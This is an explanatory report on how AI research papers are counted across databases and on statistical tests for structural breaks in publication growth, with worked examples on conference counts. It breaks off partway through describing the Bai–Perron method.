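# Discontinuous or smooth growth in AI research output: what tests for breaks can establish

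## How AI papers are counted and how their growth is described

Researchers publish several hundred thousand papers on artificial intelligence (AI) a year, and the number has grown fast for decades. People often look at a chart of that growth and name a year in which AI research "took off". Research may have changed pace that year, but steady growth at a constant percentage looks much the same on an ordinary chart. So can a gradual acceleration, a run of good years, or a database that began to cover more journals. Statistical tests can separate some of these possibilities. Each test requires a series of counts and an exact description of the change it is meant to detect.

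An annual publication count is the number of papers published in a given year that meet some rule for belonging to the field. The count depends heavily on that rule, because AI has no natural boundary. A paper that uses a neural network to find tumours might count as AI, medicine or both. The count also depends on which outlets a database covers and how a paper whose authors work in two countries is counted.

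### The main series

The chart that most readers see is published by the website Our World in Data and uses data from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET merges several bibliographic databases and uses models to flag the AI papers automatically. According to Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), these models were trained on subject tags from the preprint server arXiv and run only on papers with an English title or abstract. The series covers 2016 to 2024, and CSET warns that the data for recent years are incomplete.

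The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), CSET's data arm, lists 459,932 AI articles with an author in China for 2019–2024, or 25% of the total. That implies about 1.8 million articles over the six years, or roughly 300,000 a year. This is roughly consistent with ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, where nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up about 10% of the total. The world total on the Our World in Data chart is slightly different because it is the sum of the country counts, so it counts a paper with authors in China and the United States twice and omits papers with no recorded country.

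Older CSET figures are higher because they include Chinese-language papers. The previous version of the chart, Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), still included them too. Using that wider definition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reported 200,000 papers for 2010 and almost 500,000 for 2021.

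Stanford HAI has since changed its source. Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly records, and identifies AI papers with a program that sorts titles and abstracts into about 15,000 computer science topics. It counts about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about half the one the institute earlier gave for 2021, a gap that reflects the change in how papers are counted rather than a fall in AI research.

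Counts drawn from the same catalogue can also differ. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, used OpenAlex's own subject labels and put China's share of AI papers in 2024 at 33%, compared with Stanford HAI's 17.8%. Most of that gap probably comes from papers with no known country, which make up 39% of Stanford HAI's total. Excluding them would raise its figure for China to about 29%.

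arXiv publishes its own statistics. Researchers post papers there before peer review, so the counts are quick and come month by month, but they cover only what authors choose to post. arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025* show 136,823 new computer science articles that year, plus 15,395 cross-lists, which are papers filed mainly under another field. For all fields together, arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* (2026) put the total since 1991 at 2,980,812 on 12 March 2026. The busiest month so far was September 2026, with 40,363 submissions, according to Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who analysed the whole record.

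arXiv has no single count of AI papers. The nearest categories are artificial intelligence (6,008 papers in September 2026), machine learning (5,730), and computation and language (2,880), but adding them up would count many papers more than once. arXiv records both the date a paper was first posted and the date of its latest revision, and the economics newsletter paulgp warns that sorting papers by revision date shows a large recent increase that did not happen.

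The narrowest series comes from conference proceedings, where much of the field's most visible work appears. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) collected every paper from five leading conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS) and found 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024.

Estimates of the number of AI papers published in a year therefore range from 12,000 to almost 500,000. This disagreement matters less for measuring growth, because a database that captures a constant fraction of all AI papers gives the right growth rate even though its count is too low. Measured growth becomes inaccurate when that fraction changes, as it does when a database adds journals or changes its definition of an AI paper.

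### Growth rate and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period. If a field publishes 1,000 papers in its first year and its output grows 10% a year, it publishes 1,100, 1,210 and 1,331 papers in the next three years. The yearly increase gets larger (100, then 110, then 121) even though the growth rate stays the same.

Logarithms remove this effect. The natural logarithms of the four counts are 6.908, 7.003, 7.098 and 7.194, and each step is the same 0.095. In general, if N(t) is the count at time t, N₀ the count at the start and g the growth rate, then

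N(t) = N₀ · e^(g·t), and so ln N(t) = ln N₀ + g·t.

The second equation describes exponential growth as a straight line on a log scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios. The line's slope, g, is the growth rate. It corresponds to a yearly increase of e^g − 1, so a slope of 0.095 means growth of about 10% a year. A database that captures a constant fraction of papers still gives the correct growth rate. If it captures half of them, ln N is 0.69 lower in every year, which shifts the line down without changing its slope.

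The doubling time is ln 2 (0.693) divided by the slope, g. It is 7.3 years for growth of 10% a year and 3.3 years for growth of 23% a year.

The series above can be compared with one another and with ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which reports that English-language AI research grew 121% between 2017 and 2022.

| Series | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, English and Chinese (Stanford HAI, 2023 edition) | 2010–2021 | about 9% | about 8 years |
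| OpenAlex (Stanford HAI, 2026 edition) | 2013–2024 | about 9% | about 8 years |
| CSET, English only (ETO) | 2017–2022 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| arXiv papers with a computer science listing (Contaldi) | January 2022 – November 2025 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Five conferences (Coakley and colleagues) | 2014–2024 | 26% | 3 years |

The first two rows differ by a factor of about two in level but hardly at all in growth rate. The other rows also differ in growth rate, partly because they cover different years and partly because they measure different things. Five selective conferences, for example, can grow faster than the field as a whole. Except in the arXiv row, the rates use only the first and last year of each period, so an unusual year at either end can distort them. IJCAI did not meet in 2014, so the starting figure for the conference series covers only four conferences and its growth rate is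 somewhat too high.

### Trend, residual and p-value

No real series lies exactly on a line. The usual model for a steadily growing count is

ln N(t) = a + b·t + e(t),

where a + b·t is the trend and e(t) is the residual, the distance between the observed value and the trend at time t. A residual of 0.05 means that the count was about 5% above trend. Contaldi fitted a trend of this kind to arXiv's monthly totals from January 2010 to November 2022, with extra terms for the season and for the number of weekdays in the month. The growth rate was 9.0% a year, and the residuals had a typical size of 0.049.

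Seasonal terms matter for monthly data. In 2025 arXiv received 8,432 new computer science articles in January and 13,732 in October, a 63% increase due much more to the academic calendar than to growth. Annual totals avoid this problem but leave few data points, with nine in the current CSET chart.

A test for a break starts with a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the data would have to contradict. Here it is usually that one trend held throughout and every departure from it is noise. The analyst measures the apparent change in the data, then calculates how often noise alone would produce one at least as large. That frequency is the p-value. For example, if a computer generates 1,000 artificial series with steady growth and realistic noise, and 30 of them show an apparent change at least as large as the one in the real data, the p-value is 0.03.

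By convention, many researchers treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.03 means that steady growth would produce data like these 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance that growth was steady. The p-value also depends on how the analyst describes the noise, and a poor description gives a wrong p-value even if the arithmetic is correct.

### Level shift, slope change and inflection point

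"Took off" can mean several things, and testing for it requires specifying which one. Here τ is the date of the supposed change, and u(t) is 0 before τ and 1 from τ onwards.

A level shift is a sudden jump in the count, after which the old growth rate continues:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + d·u(t) + e(t).

On a log scale this looks like two parallel lines with a step between them. The step multiplies the count by e^d, so d = 0.2 means a lasting increase of 22%. Either a database adding a block of journals in one year or a real one-off expansion of research can produce such a step.

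A slope change alters the growth rate and leaves no jump:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + c·(t − τ)·u(t) + e(t).

The sketch is a single line that bends at the knot. Its slope is b before the knot and b + c after it. Both kinds of change are structural breaks, the general term for a date at which the parameters of a series change.

A level shift and a slope change are hard to tell apart at first. If growth goes from 10% to 23% a year, c is 0.112, and one year after the knot the count is 12% above its old trend. A level shift of 12% in that year would give the same count. Only data from later years can distinguish them, because the gap stays at 12% after a level shift but reaches 40% by the third year after a slope change.

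In mathematics, an inflection point is a point where a curve's curvature changes sign. N″(t), the rate at which the yearly increase is growing, passes through zero there. For example, a rising curve may get steeper up to the inflection point and less steep after it.

An exponential curve has no elbow. Its second derivative, g²·N(t), is positive at every date. It always seems to have taken off recently because people scale a chart's vertical axis to the latest value. If the curve grows at 10% a year, its value 24 years before the end is a tenth of the latest value, and all earlier values lie in the bottom tenth of the chart. The curve therefore seems to take off around 2000 in a chart that ends in 2024, and around 1986 in a chart of the same process that ends in 2010. Because the apparent elbow depends on when the chart ends, it doesn't mark an event in the process.

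The logistic curve, or S-curve, describes growth towards a ceiling K:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−g·(t − t₀))).

The second derivative of a logistic curve is g²·N·(1 − N/K)·(1 − 2N/K). Since N lies between 0 and the ceiling K, only the last factor can be zero, so the curve has one inflection point, at N = K/2, on the date t₀. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which makes fitting a logistic curve to early data unreliable.

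The inflection point of a logistic curve is where yearly additions peak and start to shrink, but people use the term for the moment when growth speeds up. An upward slope change is not an inflection point, because the raw count bends upwards both before and after the knot. Someone who says that AI research reached an inflection point in some year nearly always means a slope change, so tests should look for a slope change in the data.

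### From Price's law to the OECD's two growth rates

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, argued in the 1950s and 1960s that science grows exponentially, most famously in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). By Price's count, the number of scientific journals had grown about tenfold every fifty years since the eighteenth century, doubling about every 15 years. Price also remarked that most of the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time, and that the same had been true for centuries. This is another example of the moving elbow, since under exponential growth every generation seems to live just after the take-off. Price expected science to run out of people and money eventually, and the exponential to turn out to be the lower part of a logistic curve.

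An early and often repeated claim that AI publishing had sped up came from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that compiles statistics on science and the economy. Baruffaldi, van Beuzekom, Dernis and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and measuring developments in artificial intelligence*, found that AI publications had increased by 23% a year since 2015. The think tank ITIF gives the growth rates as 10% a year from 2005 to 2015 and 23% a year from 2015 to 2018. The researchers took keywords from papers that the Scopus database classes as AI, then widened and checked the list with text mining and expert advice. *Identifying and Measuring Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, where some of the researchers worked, also mentions an earlier acceleration in the early 2000s.

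In this report's terms, the OECD figures describe a slope change with its knot at 2015. The difference is large, but the faster period consists of only three yearly increases. Comparing the two periods' averages also does not test for a break, because almost any series will give two different averages if it is split at a year chosen after looking at the data.

The OpenAlex series also fits the claim badly. It has 102,000 papers in 2013. Two years of 10% growth and three of 23% would bring the total to about 230,000 in 2018, and growth would then have had to fall to 2% a year to reach 258,000 in 2024. Such slow growth after 2018 is hard to reconcile with ETO's finding that AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022. It is more likely that the databases differ in what they count, and that the change of pace the OECD found in Scopus is much weaker, or absent, in Stanford HAI's version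 of OpenAlex.

Forecasters care about the difference because extending a steady trend is the simplest way to forecast, but after a break, extending the old trend gives poor forecasts. On the OECD's figures, extending the 10% annual growth trend from 2015 would have predicted 28% too few papers for 2018. Believing in a break can also lead to errors. Someone who took 23% as the new annual growth rate in 2018 would have expected the count to grow 3.5-fold by 2024, but the OpenAlex series grew only 2.5-fold over the eleven years from 2013.

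## Testing for a break at a date fixed in advance

The OECD's comparison of averages did not test for a break. An analyst who chooses the date of the supposed change before looking at the data can use standard tests, the best known of which is the economist Gregory Chow's. His *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions* (1960) shows how to test whether later observations belong to the same regression line as earlier ones.

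This section uses a short series of conference paper counts as its example. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) counted the papers accepted at the conferences ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning). They write that growth was moderate from 2017 to 2021 and "accelerated noticeably from 2022 onward".

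| Year | Papers (N) | Increase | Growth | ln N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 | – | – | 7.802 |
| 2018 | 3,614 | 1,169 | 48% | 8.193 |
| 2019 | 5,438 | 1,824 | 50% | 8.601 |
| 2020 | 6,389 | 951 | 17% | 8.762 |
| 2021 | 7,875 | 1,486 | 23% | 8.971 |
| 2022 | 8,733 | 858 | 11% | 9.075 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 3,388 | 39% | 9.403 |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 2,278 | 19% | 9.575 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 5,401 | 38% | 9.893 |

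The ACL counts are doubtful, but the calculations below take the totals as published.

### The Chow test

The Chow test compares the fit of one line through the whole series with the fit of two separate lines, one for each side of the date. The example below applies it to the logarithms in the table, with a break at 2022.

1. Fit one line to all nine points. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals. Here the line has a slope of 0.240, or 27% a year, and the sum is S₁ = 0.0721.
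2. Fit one line to 2017–2021 and another to 2022–2025. Their sums are 0.0312 and 0.0046, which together make S₂ = 0.0358.
3. Form the F statistic. Two lines never fit worse than one, because they have more parameters to adjust, so a smaller sum is not yet evidence of a break. F divides the improvement per extra parameter by the error that remains per spare data point:

 F = [(S₁ − S₂) / m] / [S₂ / (n − 2m)],

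 where m is the number of parameters in each line (2) and n is the number of data points (9). This gives F = (0.0363 / 2) / (0.0358 / 5) = 2.5.
4. Find the p-value. If a single line held throughout, F would exceed 2.5 about 17% of the time, so p = 0.17 and the test does not reject steady growth.

Hansen (1992) lists three other ways to reach the same result. One adds indicator variables to a single regression, so that the line can have a different intercept and slope after the date, and then tests whether the added coefficients differ from zero. The manual page for *estat sbknown*, a command in the statistics program Stata, describes this version.

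Step 4 assumes that the residuals are independent, normally distributed, and equally spread before and after the break. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends a Wald test, a closely related test that can allow for unequal spread. However, the usual p-values for Wald tests come from an approximation that is reliable only with many observations on both sides of the break. For the F statistic above, that approximation would give a p-value of 0.08 instead of 0.17.

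Autocorrelation can cause larger errors. *Searching for a Break in GNP* (Christiano, 1988) examined 158 quarters of US output and generated 1,000 artificial series with an unbroken trend and the same autocorrelation as the real one. In the standard tables, a break is significant at the 5% level if F exceeds 3.1. For a date in the middle of the artificial series, F exceeded 3.1 about 20% of the time, and the correct threshold was 5.5. This date was chosen without looking at the data, so the error came entirely from the description of the noise.

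A significant Chow test also doesn't show what kind of change took place. In the conference series, the separate lines rise by 34% a year before 2022 and 30% a year from 2022 on. Both are steeper than the single line because the later one starts 22% below the point the earlier one would have reached. If the test had been significant, it would have pointed to a drop in 2022 followed by slightly slower growth, rather than a take-off.

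### Segmented regression

A claim that growth accelerated calls for a test of the slope alone. Segmented regression provides one by making the two lines meet:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k) + e(t).

This is the slope-change model from the previous section, with the knot now written as k. The slope change is still c. The term max(0, t − k) is zero up to the knot and then equals the number of years since the knot. With a knot at 2022, its values for the nine conference years are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3.

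Researchers who study publishing have used the method for years. *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), for example, fitted segments to the logarithm of the yearly number of cited references.

The test divides the estimate of c by its standard error, the typical size of the error that noise produces in the estimate. For the logarithms, the residuals leave a sum of squares of 0.0695. Dividing by the six spare data points and taking the square root gives a typical residual of 0.108, or about 11%. The spacing of the nine years around the knot turns this into a standard error for c of 0.548 × 0.108 = 0.059. The ratio, called t, is then −0.028 / 0.059, or about −0.5. The same steps work for the raw counts:

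| | Raw counts | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before 2022 | 1,230 papers a year | 0.250 (28% a year) |
| Slope after 2022 | 3,414 papers a year | 0.222 (25% a year) |
| Slope change, c | 2,184 | −0.028 |
| Standard error of c | 346 | 0.059 |
| t | 6.3 | −0.5 |
| p-value | 0.0007 | 0.65 |

The slope of the raw counts nearly triples, with a p-value far below 0.05, but on a log scale growth slows slightly, by an amount well within the noise. With nine points, the test could have missed a moderate change in either direction, but the data don't support an acceleration in 2022.

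### Why raw counts produce a break

The two results concern different questions. A straight line through raw counts represents a field that adds the same number of papers every year. The test correctly rejects that model, but it would do so for almost any field that grows by a steady percentage.

A segmented regression on raw counts can show a break even when the growth rate is constant. If the five conferences had grown from 2,445 papers to 19,800 at exactly 29.9% a year, with no noise, a regression with a knot at 2022 would give a slope of 1,256 papers a year before the knot and 3,715 after it, with t = 8.9. This apparent break is clearer than in the real data, although the growth rate did not change in 2022. The same regression on logarithms would give a slope change of exactly zero.

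This happens because an exponential curve gets steeper in proportion to the count. Wherever the analyst puts the knot, the later years are steeper than the earlier ones, so letting the line bend upwards there improves the fit. The real series behaves the same way, and knots at 2021 and 2023 also give p-values below 0.05 on raw counts. The p-values are unreliable here because the residuals from straight lines follow the curve instead of scattering at random.

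Khanbayov and Kurban do not run a test of this kind. They put average growth at 29.9% a year and call the trajectory both exponential and "super-linear", meaning faster than a straight line. Steady growth fits both descriptions. They treat it as a sign of acceleration that a single year's increase in 2023–2025 exceeded the whole 2017 total, but the artificial series also passes that mark, first in 2023. In percentage terms, the conferences grew faster from 2017 to 2021, the period the paper calls moderate, than in the next four years (34% a year against 26%). The conferences did add more papers each year after 2022, which matters to anyone who has to find reviewers, but this is not evidence that the growth rate changed.

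### Adding a jump

Segmented regression with lines that meet cannot represent a sudden step. Researchers who evaluate policies therefore often add a level-shift term:

ln N(t) = a + b·t + d·u(t) + c·(t − k)·u(t) + e(t),

where u(t) again switches from 0 to 1 at the date, d is the jump and c is the slope change. This design is called interrupted time series, and it uses the old trend, carried forward, as an estimate of what would have happened without the event. With both terms included, it fits the same two lines as the Chow test but reports the jump and the slope change separately.

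In the conference series, the jump is −0.246 (p = 0.08), the 22% drop mentioned above. The slope change stays at −0.028 because of where 2022 falls among the nine years; usually the two estimates affect each other. The apparent drop reflects a weak 2022, when the total grew by only 11%.

Much of the guidance on the method comes from public health. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, use the example of Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. They analyze 59 months of hospital admissions for acute coronary events such as heart attacks. Earlier research suggested that the acute effects of smoke disappear soon after exposure ends, so their model includes an immediate jump but no change in slope. It estimates that admissions fell by 11%. The tutorial advises researchers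 to choose between a jump, a slope change and a delayed effect before they look at the outcome, because if they choose whichever fits best, they are more likely to mistake a chance fluctuation for an effect.

The coding of the slope term also affects what the coefficient on u(t) measures. Lopez Bernal and colleagues multiply u(t) by the time since the start of the study instead of the time since the intervention. The coefficient is then the gap between the two lines at the start of the study, not at the date of interest. For the conference series with time counted from 2017, it would be −0.106 instead of −0.246, although the fitted lines are identical. Someone who read it as the jump would get a drop of 10% instead of 22%.

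A delayed effect can produce a misleading jump. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, studied 69,632 preprints on the medical server medRxiv to see whether authors used the long dash, a supposed mark of AI-written text, more often after the release of ChatGPT. The share of discussion sections with at least one long dash stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. With the break fixed at the release date, the model showed a strong upward change in slope and a negative jump. Authors probably did not suddenly give up long dashes in December 2022. A line steep enough to reach the 2025 values starts below the actual values in 2023, and this low start appears as a negative jump. A publication count could show the same pattern, since papers take months to write.

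### Poisson and negative binomial versions

Taking the logarithm of each count works well when counts are in the thousands. It works poorly for small counts and fails for a year with no papers, because zero has no logarithm. Poisson regression avoids the problem by modelling the logarithm of the expected count, μ(t):

ln μ(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − k).

The slopes are still growth rates. The observed count varies around the expected count μ(t) according to the Poisson distribution, which describes the number of events when each occurs independently of the others. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so a year with an expected count of 10,000 papers should have a standard deviation of 100 papers, or 1%.

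Real publication counts vary far more than that. Conferences change their acceptance policies, and a popular topic brings in many papers at once, so papers are not independent events. In the conference series, a plain Poisson regression with a knot at 2022 estimates growth at 26% a year before the knot and 27% after it. The slope change is 0.011, with a p-value of 0.049, just below the conventional 0.05 threshold. That p-value is too low because Poisson variation would produce deviations of only 1–2%, while the typical deviation is about 10%.

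One check for overdispersion divides each year's squared residual by the fitted count, adds up the results, and divides the total by the number of data points minus the number of fitted parameters. The answer should be close to 1 for Poisson data, but for the conference series it is 62, which is severe overdispersion. The usual correction, quasi-Poisson, keeps the estimates and multiplies their standard errors by the square root of this figure, here 7.8. This raises the p-value for the slope change from 0.049 to 0.81.

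Negative binomial regression accounts for the extra variation by setting the variance to μ + α·μ², where α is estimated from the data. If α is zero, the model reduces to Poisson regression. When counts are large, the second term is much larger than the first, and the noise is a roughly constant percentage of the count, as in a regression on logarithms. The negative binomial version therefore gives a slope change of about −0.03 for the conferences, nearly the same as in the logarithmic version.

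Small counts often have little overdispersion. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, fitted a segmented Poisson regression to the 109 security bulletins issued for the Qubes operating system over about fifteen years. The dispersion statistic was 1.16, and the estimated α was practically zero. The knot was placed at 2018 because the system's architecture changed around then, a reason independent of the counts. Growth after 2018 did not differ significantly from zero. Dropping the incomplete year 2025 moved the estimate from −0.058 to −0.001, which shows that an incomplete final year can distort the estimated trend.

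### What "in advance" requires

The p-values above are valid only if the analyst would have tested the same date whatever the data looked like. This condition is hard to meet. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists "know" that it slowed growth in many countries because they saw output slow down afterwards. An ordinary test of that date on the same figures cannot independently confirm the slowdown, because economists chose the date partly by looking at those figures.

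The usual candidate dates for a break in AI research have the same weakness, because people usually pick them after seeing the publication curve rise. These dates are 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin; 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models; and 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The field has had many other important events that people could have picked. Testing three dates at the 5% level and reporting the best result would give a 14% chance of at least one false break if the tests were independent (1 − 0.95³).

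Picking the break date from the data produces too many false alarms, even when the search is limited to the years around a famous event. Christiano simulated an analyst who believes that the oil shock broke the trend in US output and picks the quarter between 1973 and 1978 that most favours a break. Even with thresholds corrected for autocorrelation, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% found a break in about 20% of the simulated series that had none. Taking the date from a colleague who has seen the chart makes the p-value too low in the same way. Searching the whole series for the best date raises the false-alarm rate further and needs its own thresholds.

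For the test to be fair, the analyst has to fix the data source, the rule for counting a paper, the scale, the form of the change and the last year of data along with the year of the break, ideally before the later data exist. A researcher who predicted in early 2023 that the growth rate of conference papers would rise from that year could test the prediction properly with the totals for 2023 to 2025. Switching to another database after seeing the curve helps only a little, because the databases contain many of the same papers.

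Czuma came close to this standard by registering the date, the model and the thresholds for a large effect before running the main analysis. But the author's earlier exploratory work on the same server had already suggested a rise. One planned check therefore excluded papers that appeared in both studies, and the result held.

The date must also match the mechanism. ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, so a knot at 2022 treats a year that was almost over as the start of its influence. *Return of the solo author* (2026), a study of how many papers have a single author, compares trends before and after each year. To address this problem, it adds monthly estimates split at the release date and versions that leave out the transition period. The mismatch is larger for conferences, because ICLR and CVPR had closed submissions for their 2023 meetings before the release. ChatGPT could therefore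 hardly have affected their totals before 2024. Moving the knot in the conference series to 2023 makes little difference on the log scale, where the slope change is −0.02 (t = −0.3).

Choosing a date after seeing the curve makes p-values too small. This bias is another reason to doubt the raw-count result, but it cannot explain why the test on logarithms found no acceleration.

An analyst who fixes the date in advance but tests many series will still find some breaks by chance. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, fitted segmented regressions with a break at 2022 to the yearly frequency of 14,484 words in scientific papers. They found a significant surge for 796, a decline for 199 and a rise followed by a drop for 71. A threshold of 0.05 would flag about 720 of the words even if every trend were steady, so screening on this scale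 needs a stricter threshold. A change at the expected date can also have a cause other than the one the analyst suspects. In the same study, biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of the effect disappeared once the researchers removed standard phrases, such as those about licensing and authorship.

One check on a date chosen in advance is to repeat the test at placebo dates. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) did this for features of writing such as long dashes and sentence structure, using January of each year from 2018 to 2021 as placebos. Many of the placebo dates also showed changes, often in the same direction as the change at ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For long dashes in AI papers, the standardised slope change was 0.47 at the 2018 placebo, 1.18 at the 2021 placebo and 2.35 at the release. The release date gave the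 largest change in 19 of 20 comparisons, so something probably did speed up around then. But the steady rise across the placebo dates suggests that writing was already changing at an increasing pace, which an ordinary p-value for the release date alone would not have shown.

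## Searching for a break whose date is unknown

An analyst with no date in mind can test every year and keep the one with the strongest result. The table shows the results of this search for the five-conference series, using segmented regression on the logarithms. For a single slope change, F is the square of the t used earlier. Here it has 1 and 6 degrees of freedom, because the break adds one parameter and there are six more data points than fitted parameters.

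| Knot | Growth before | Growth after | F | Ordinary p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 61% | 25% | 7.1 | 0.04 |
| 2019 | 45% | 23.5% | 14.1 | 0.009 |
| 2020 | 35% | 23% | 4.2 | 0.09 |
| 2021 | 31% | 23.5% | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 2022 | 28% | 25% | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 2023 | 28% | 25% | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | 27% | 30% | 0.02 | 0.89 |

The best-fitting knot is 2019, and it marks a slowdown. The ordinary p-value of 0.009 would be valid only if that date had been fixed in advance. Because the search covered seven knots, the p-value should be the probability that noise alone would produce an F statistic this large at one or more of them, which is higher than 0.009.

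### The sup-F test

If growth is steady and the noise is independent and normally distributed, F exceeds the usual 5% threshold of 6.0 at one or more of the seven knots about 20% of the time. The rate would be 30% for seven independent tests, but it is lower here because neighbouring knots divide the years in almost the same way. For example, the estimated slope changes at 2019 and 2020 have a correlation of 0.91.

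The economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest statistic over all dates around 1960, but the usual tables do not apply to a maximum. Donald Andrews worked out suitable thresholds in 1993. The resulting Quandt–Andrews test, or sup-F test, works as follows:

1. Choose the range of candidate dates. Analysts commonly leave out the first and last 15% of the series, where a line would rest on very few points.
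2. Calculate F for a break at each remaining date.
3. Take the largest F. Its date is the estimated date of the break.
4. Compare that F with the distribution of the largest F in series that have no break.

The test assumes at most one break and returns a date and a p-value. For a long series with one changing parameter, and with the first and last 15% of dates excluded from the search, Andrews's 5% threshold is about 8.7, compared with 3.8 for a date fixed in advance. His tables don't cover regressions on a time trend, or series as short as nine years. For those, the analyst can simulate thousands of series of the same length with no break, search each one in the same way and record the largest F.

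With nine years of data and independent normal noise, the thresholds and corrected p-values can be calculated from the correlations between neighbouring knots, without simulation. The 5% threshold is about 13.8 for a search over all seven knots and 11.3 for a search from 2019 to 2023. The corrected p-value of the 2019 slowdown is just under 0.05 for the wider search and about 0.03 for the narrower one.

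This is weak evidence because the faster period contains only two yearly increases, 48% and 50%, and the calculation ignores autocorrelation. The result also depends on whether the two fitted lines must meet at the break. If they need not, the best fit starts a new line in 2020, with F = 8.8 and an ordinary p-value of 0.023. Requiring at least three years on each side leaves four possible dates, so the p-value corrected for the search could be as high as 0.09 (4 × 0.023). Part of the slowdown may also come from young conferences growing quickly at first and then more slowly. Khanbayov and Kurban report that ICLR accepted 198 papers in 2017 and about nineteen times as many in 2025.

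### Breaks in countries' shares

Hung searched for breaks in countries' shares of AI publications from 2000 to 2025. For each country, Hung fitted separate straight lines to the share before and after each candidate year from 2004 to 2022 and kept the year with the largest Chow F statistic.

| Country | Break year | F | Significance after correcting for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2012 | 29.5 | 0.1% level |
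| EU27 | 2012 | 28.8 | 0.1% level |
| India | 2012 | 11.4 | 1% level |
| United States | 2006 | 25.7 | 0.1% level |
| Japan | 2006 | 8.8 | 5% level |

The significance markers in Hung's chart use conventional p-values, which put India below 0.001 and Japan below 0.01. The paper's text corrects for the search by comparing each F with the largest F in 200,000 simulated series of 26 years, each with one linear trend and independent noise. A rough check agrees with the simulations. Multiplying the conventional p-values, about 0.0004 for India and 0.0016 for Japan, by the 19 candidate years gives upper limits of 0.008 and 0.03 for the corrected p-values.

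The simulation does not remove the problem of autocorrelation. A country's share in one year is close to its share the year before, and Hung warns that this may inflate F further. The results for India and Japan are the most vulnerable to this inflation.

Shares sum to 100%, so a gain for one country is a loss for others, and the three breaks in 2012 are not independent evidence of a worldwide change. China's gains in 2004, 2006 and 2022 coincided with the three largest falls in the US share. A break in China's share can create breaks in other countries' shares even if researchers there carry on as before. Hung treats the common date as "indicative, but not conclusive" of a wider transition.

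The direction of China's break also fits poorly with the idea that deep learning, the neural-network methods that spread from 2012, started the country's rise. China's share grew from 5% in 2000 to 29% in 2010, fell to 17% by 2015 and reached 36% in 2025. The 2012 break marks the end of the first expansion. A single break cannot represent a rise, a fall and another rise, and much of the large F comes from how badly one straight line fits that path.

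None of this shows when the number of papers changed, because a country's share can fall while its output grows, as long as output grows faster in the rest of the world.

Hung also tested whether publishing became more concentrated among countries after 2012 and found a significant upward trend for 2013–2025. Because the search had suggested the dividing year, Hung treats the trend as a description of the period, not as confirmation that a new trend began then.

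### How precisely the data date a break

A search always returns a best date, even when other dates fit nearly as well. One way to measure the uncertainty is to keep every knot whose sum of squared residuals is not significantly larger than the smallest one. For the conferences, this leaves 2018, 2019 and 2020 as an approximate 95% confidence range. If the knot can fall between years, the best position is about 2018.8, which fits only slightly better than 2019.

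A Bayesian analysis gives each date a probability instead:

1. Assign a prior probability to every candidate date, and prior distributions to the growth rates and the size of the noise.
2. For each date, calculate how probable the observed series is, averaging over all the growth rates and noise levels that the priors allow.
3. Multiply by the prior probability of the date and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

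With equal prior probabilities for the seven knots and flat priors for the other parameters, the posterior probability is 58% for 2019, 28% for 2018 and 6% for 2020, with the remaining 8% spread over the other four years. The choice of prior matters in a series this short. An approximation based on BIC, which corresponds to a different prior, gives 2019 a probability of 82%.

These probabilities assume exactly one knot. They would sum to 1 even for a series that grew at a constant rate, so a peak at 2019 is not evidence that anything changed. To compare one knot with none, the analyst must also specify a prior for the size of the slope change. This prior can't be flat over all possible sizes, because the comparison would then have no defined value. More elaborate versions also put a prior on the number of breaks and return probabilities for both the number and the dates.

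### Searching for several breaks

A test for a single break can miss two breaks in opposite directions because they can offset each other. *Multiple Testing of Local Extrema for Detection of Structural Breaks* (He, Cheng and Zhao, 2023) reviews the main methods for finding several breaks at once. The methods differ in whether the fitted lines must meet at each break, how the search proceeds, and what rule ends it.

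**Bai–Perron.** Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard approach in economics, which extends the Chow test to several dates.

1. Set a minimum segment length and a maximum number of breaks.
2. Fit a separate regression to every stretch of the series that is long enough, and store its sum of squared residuals.
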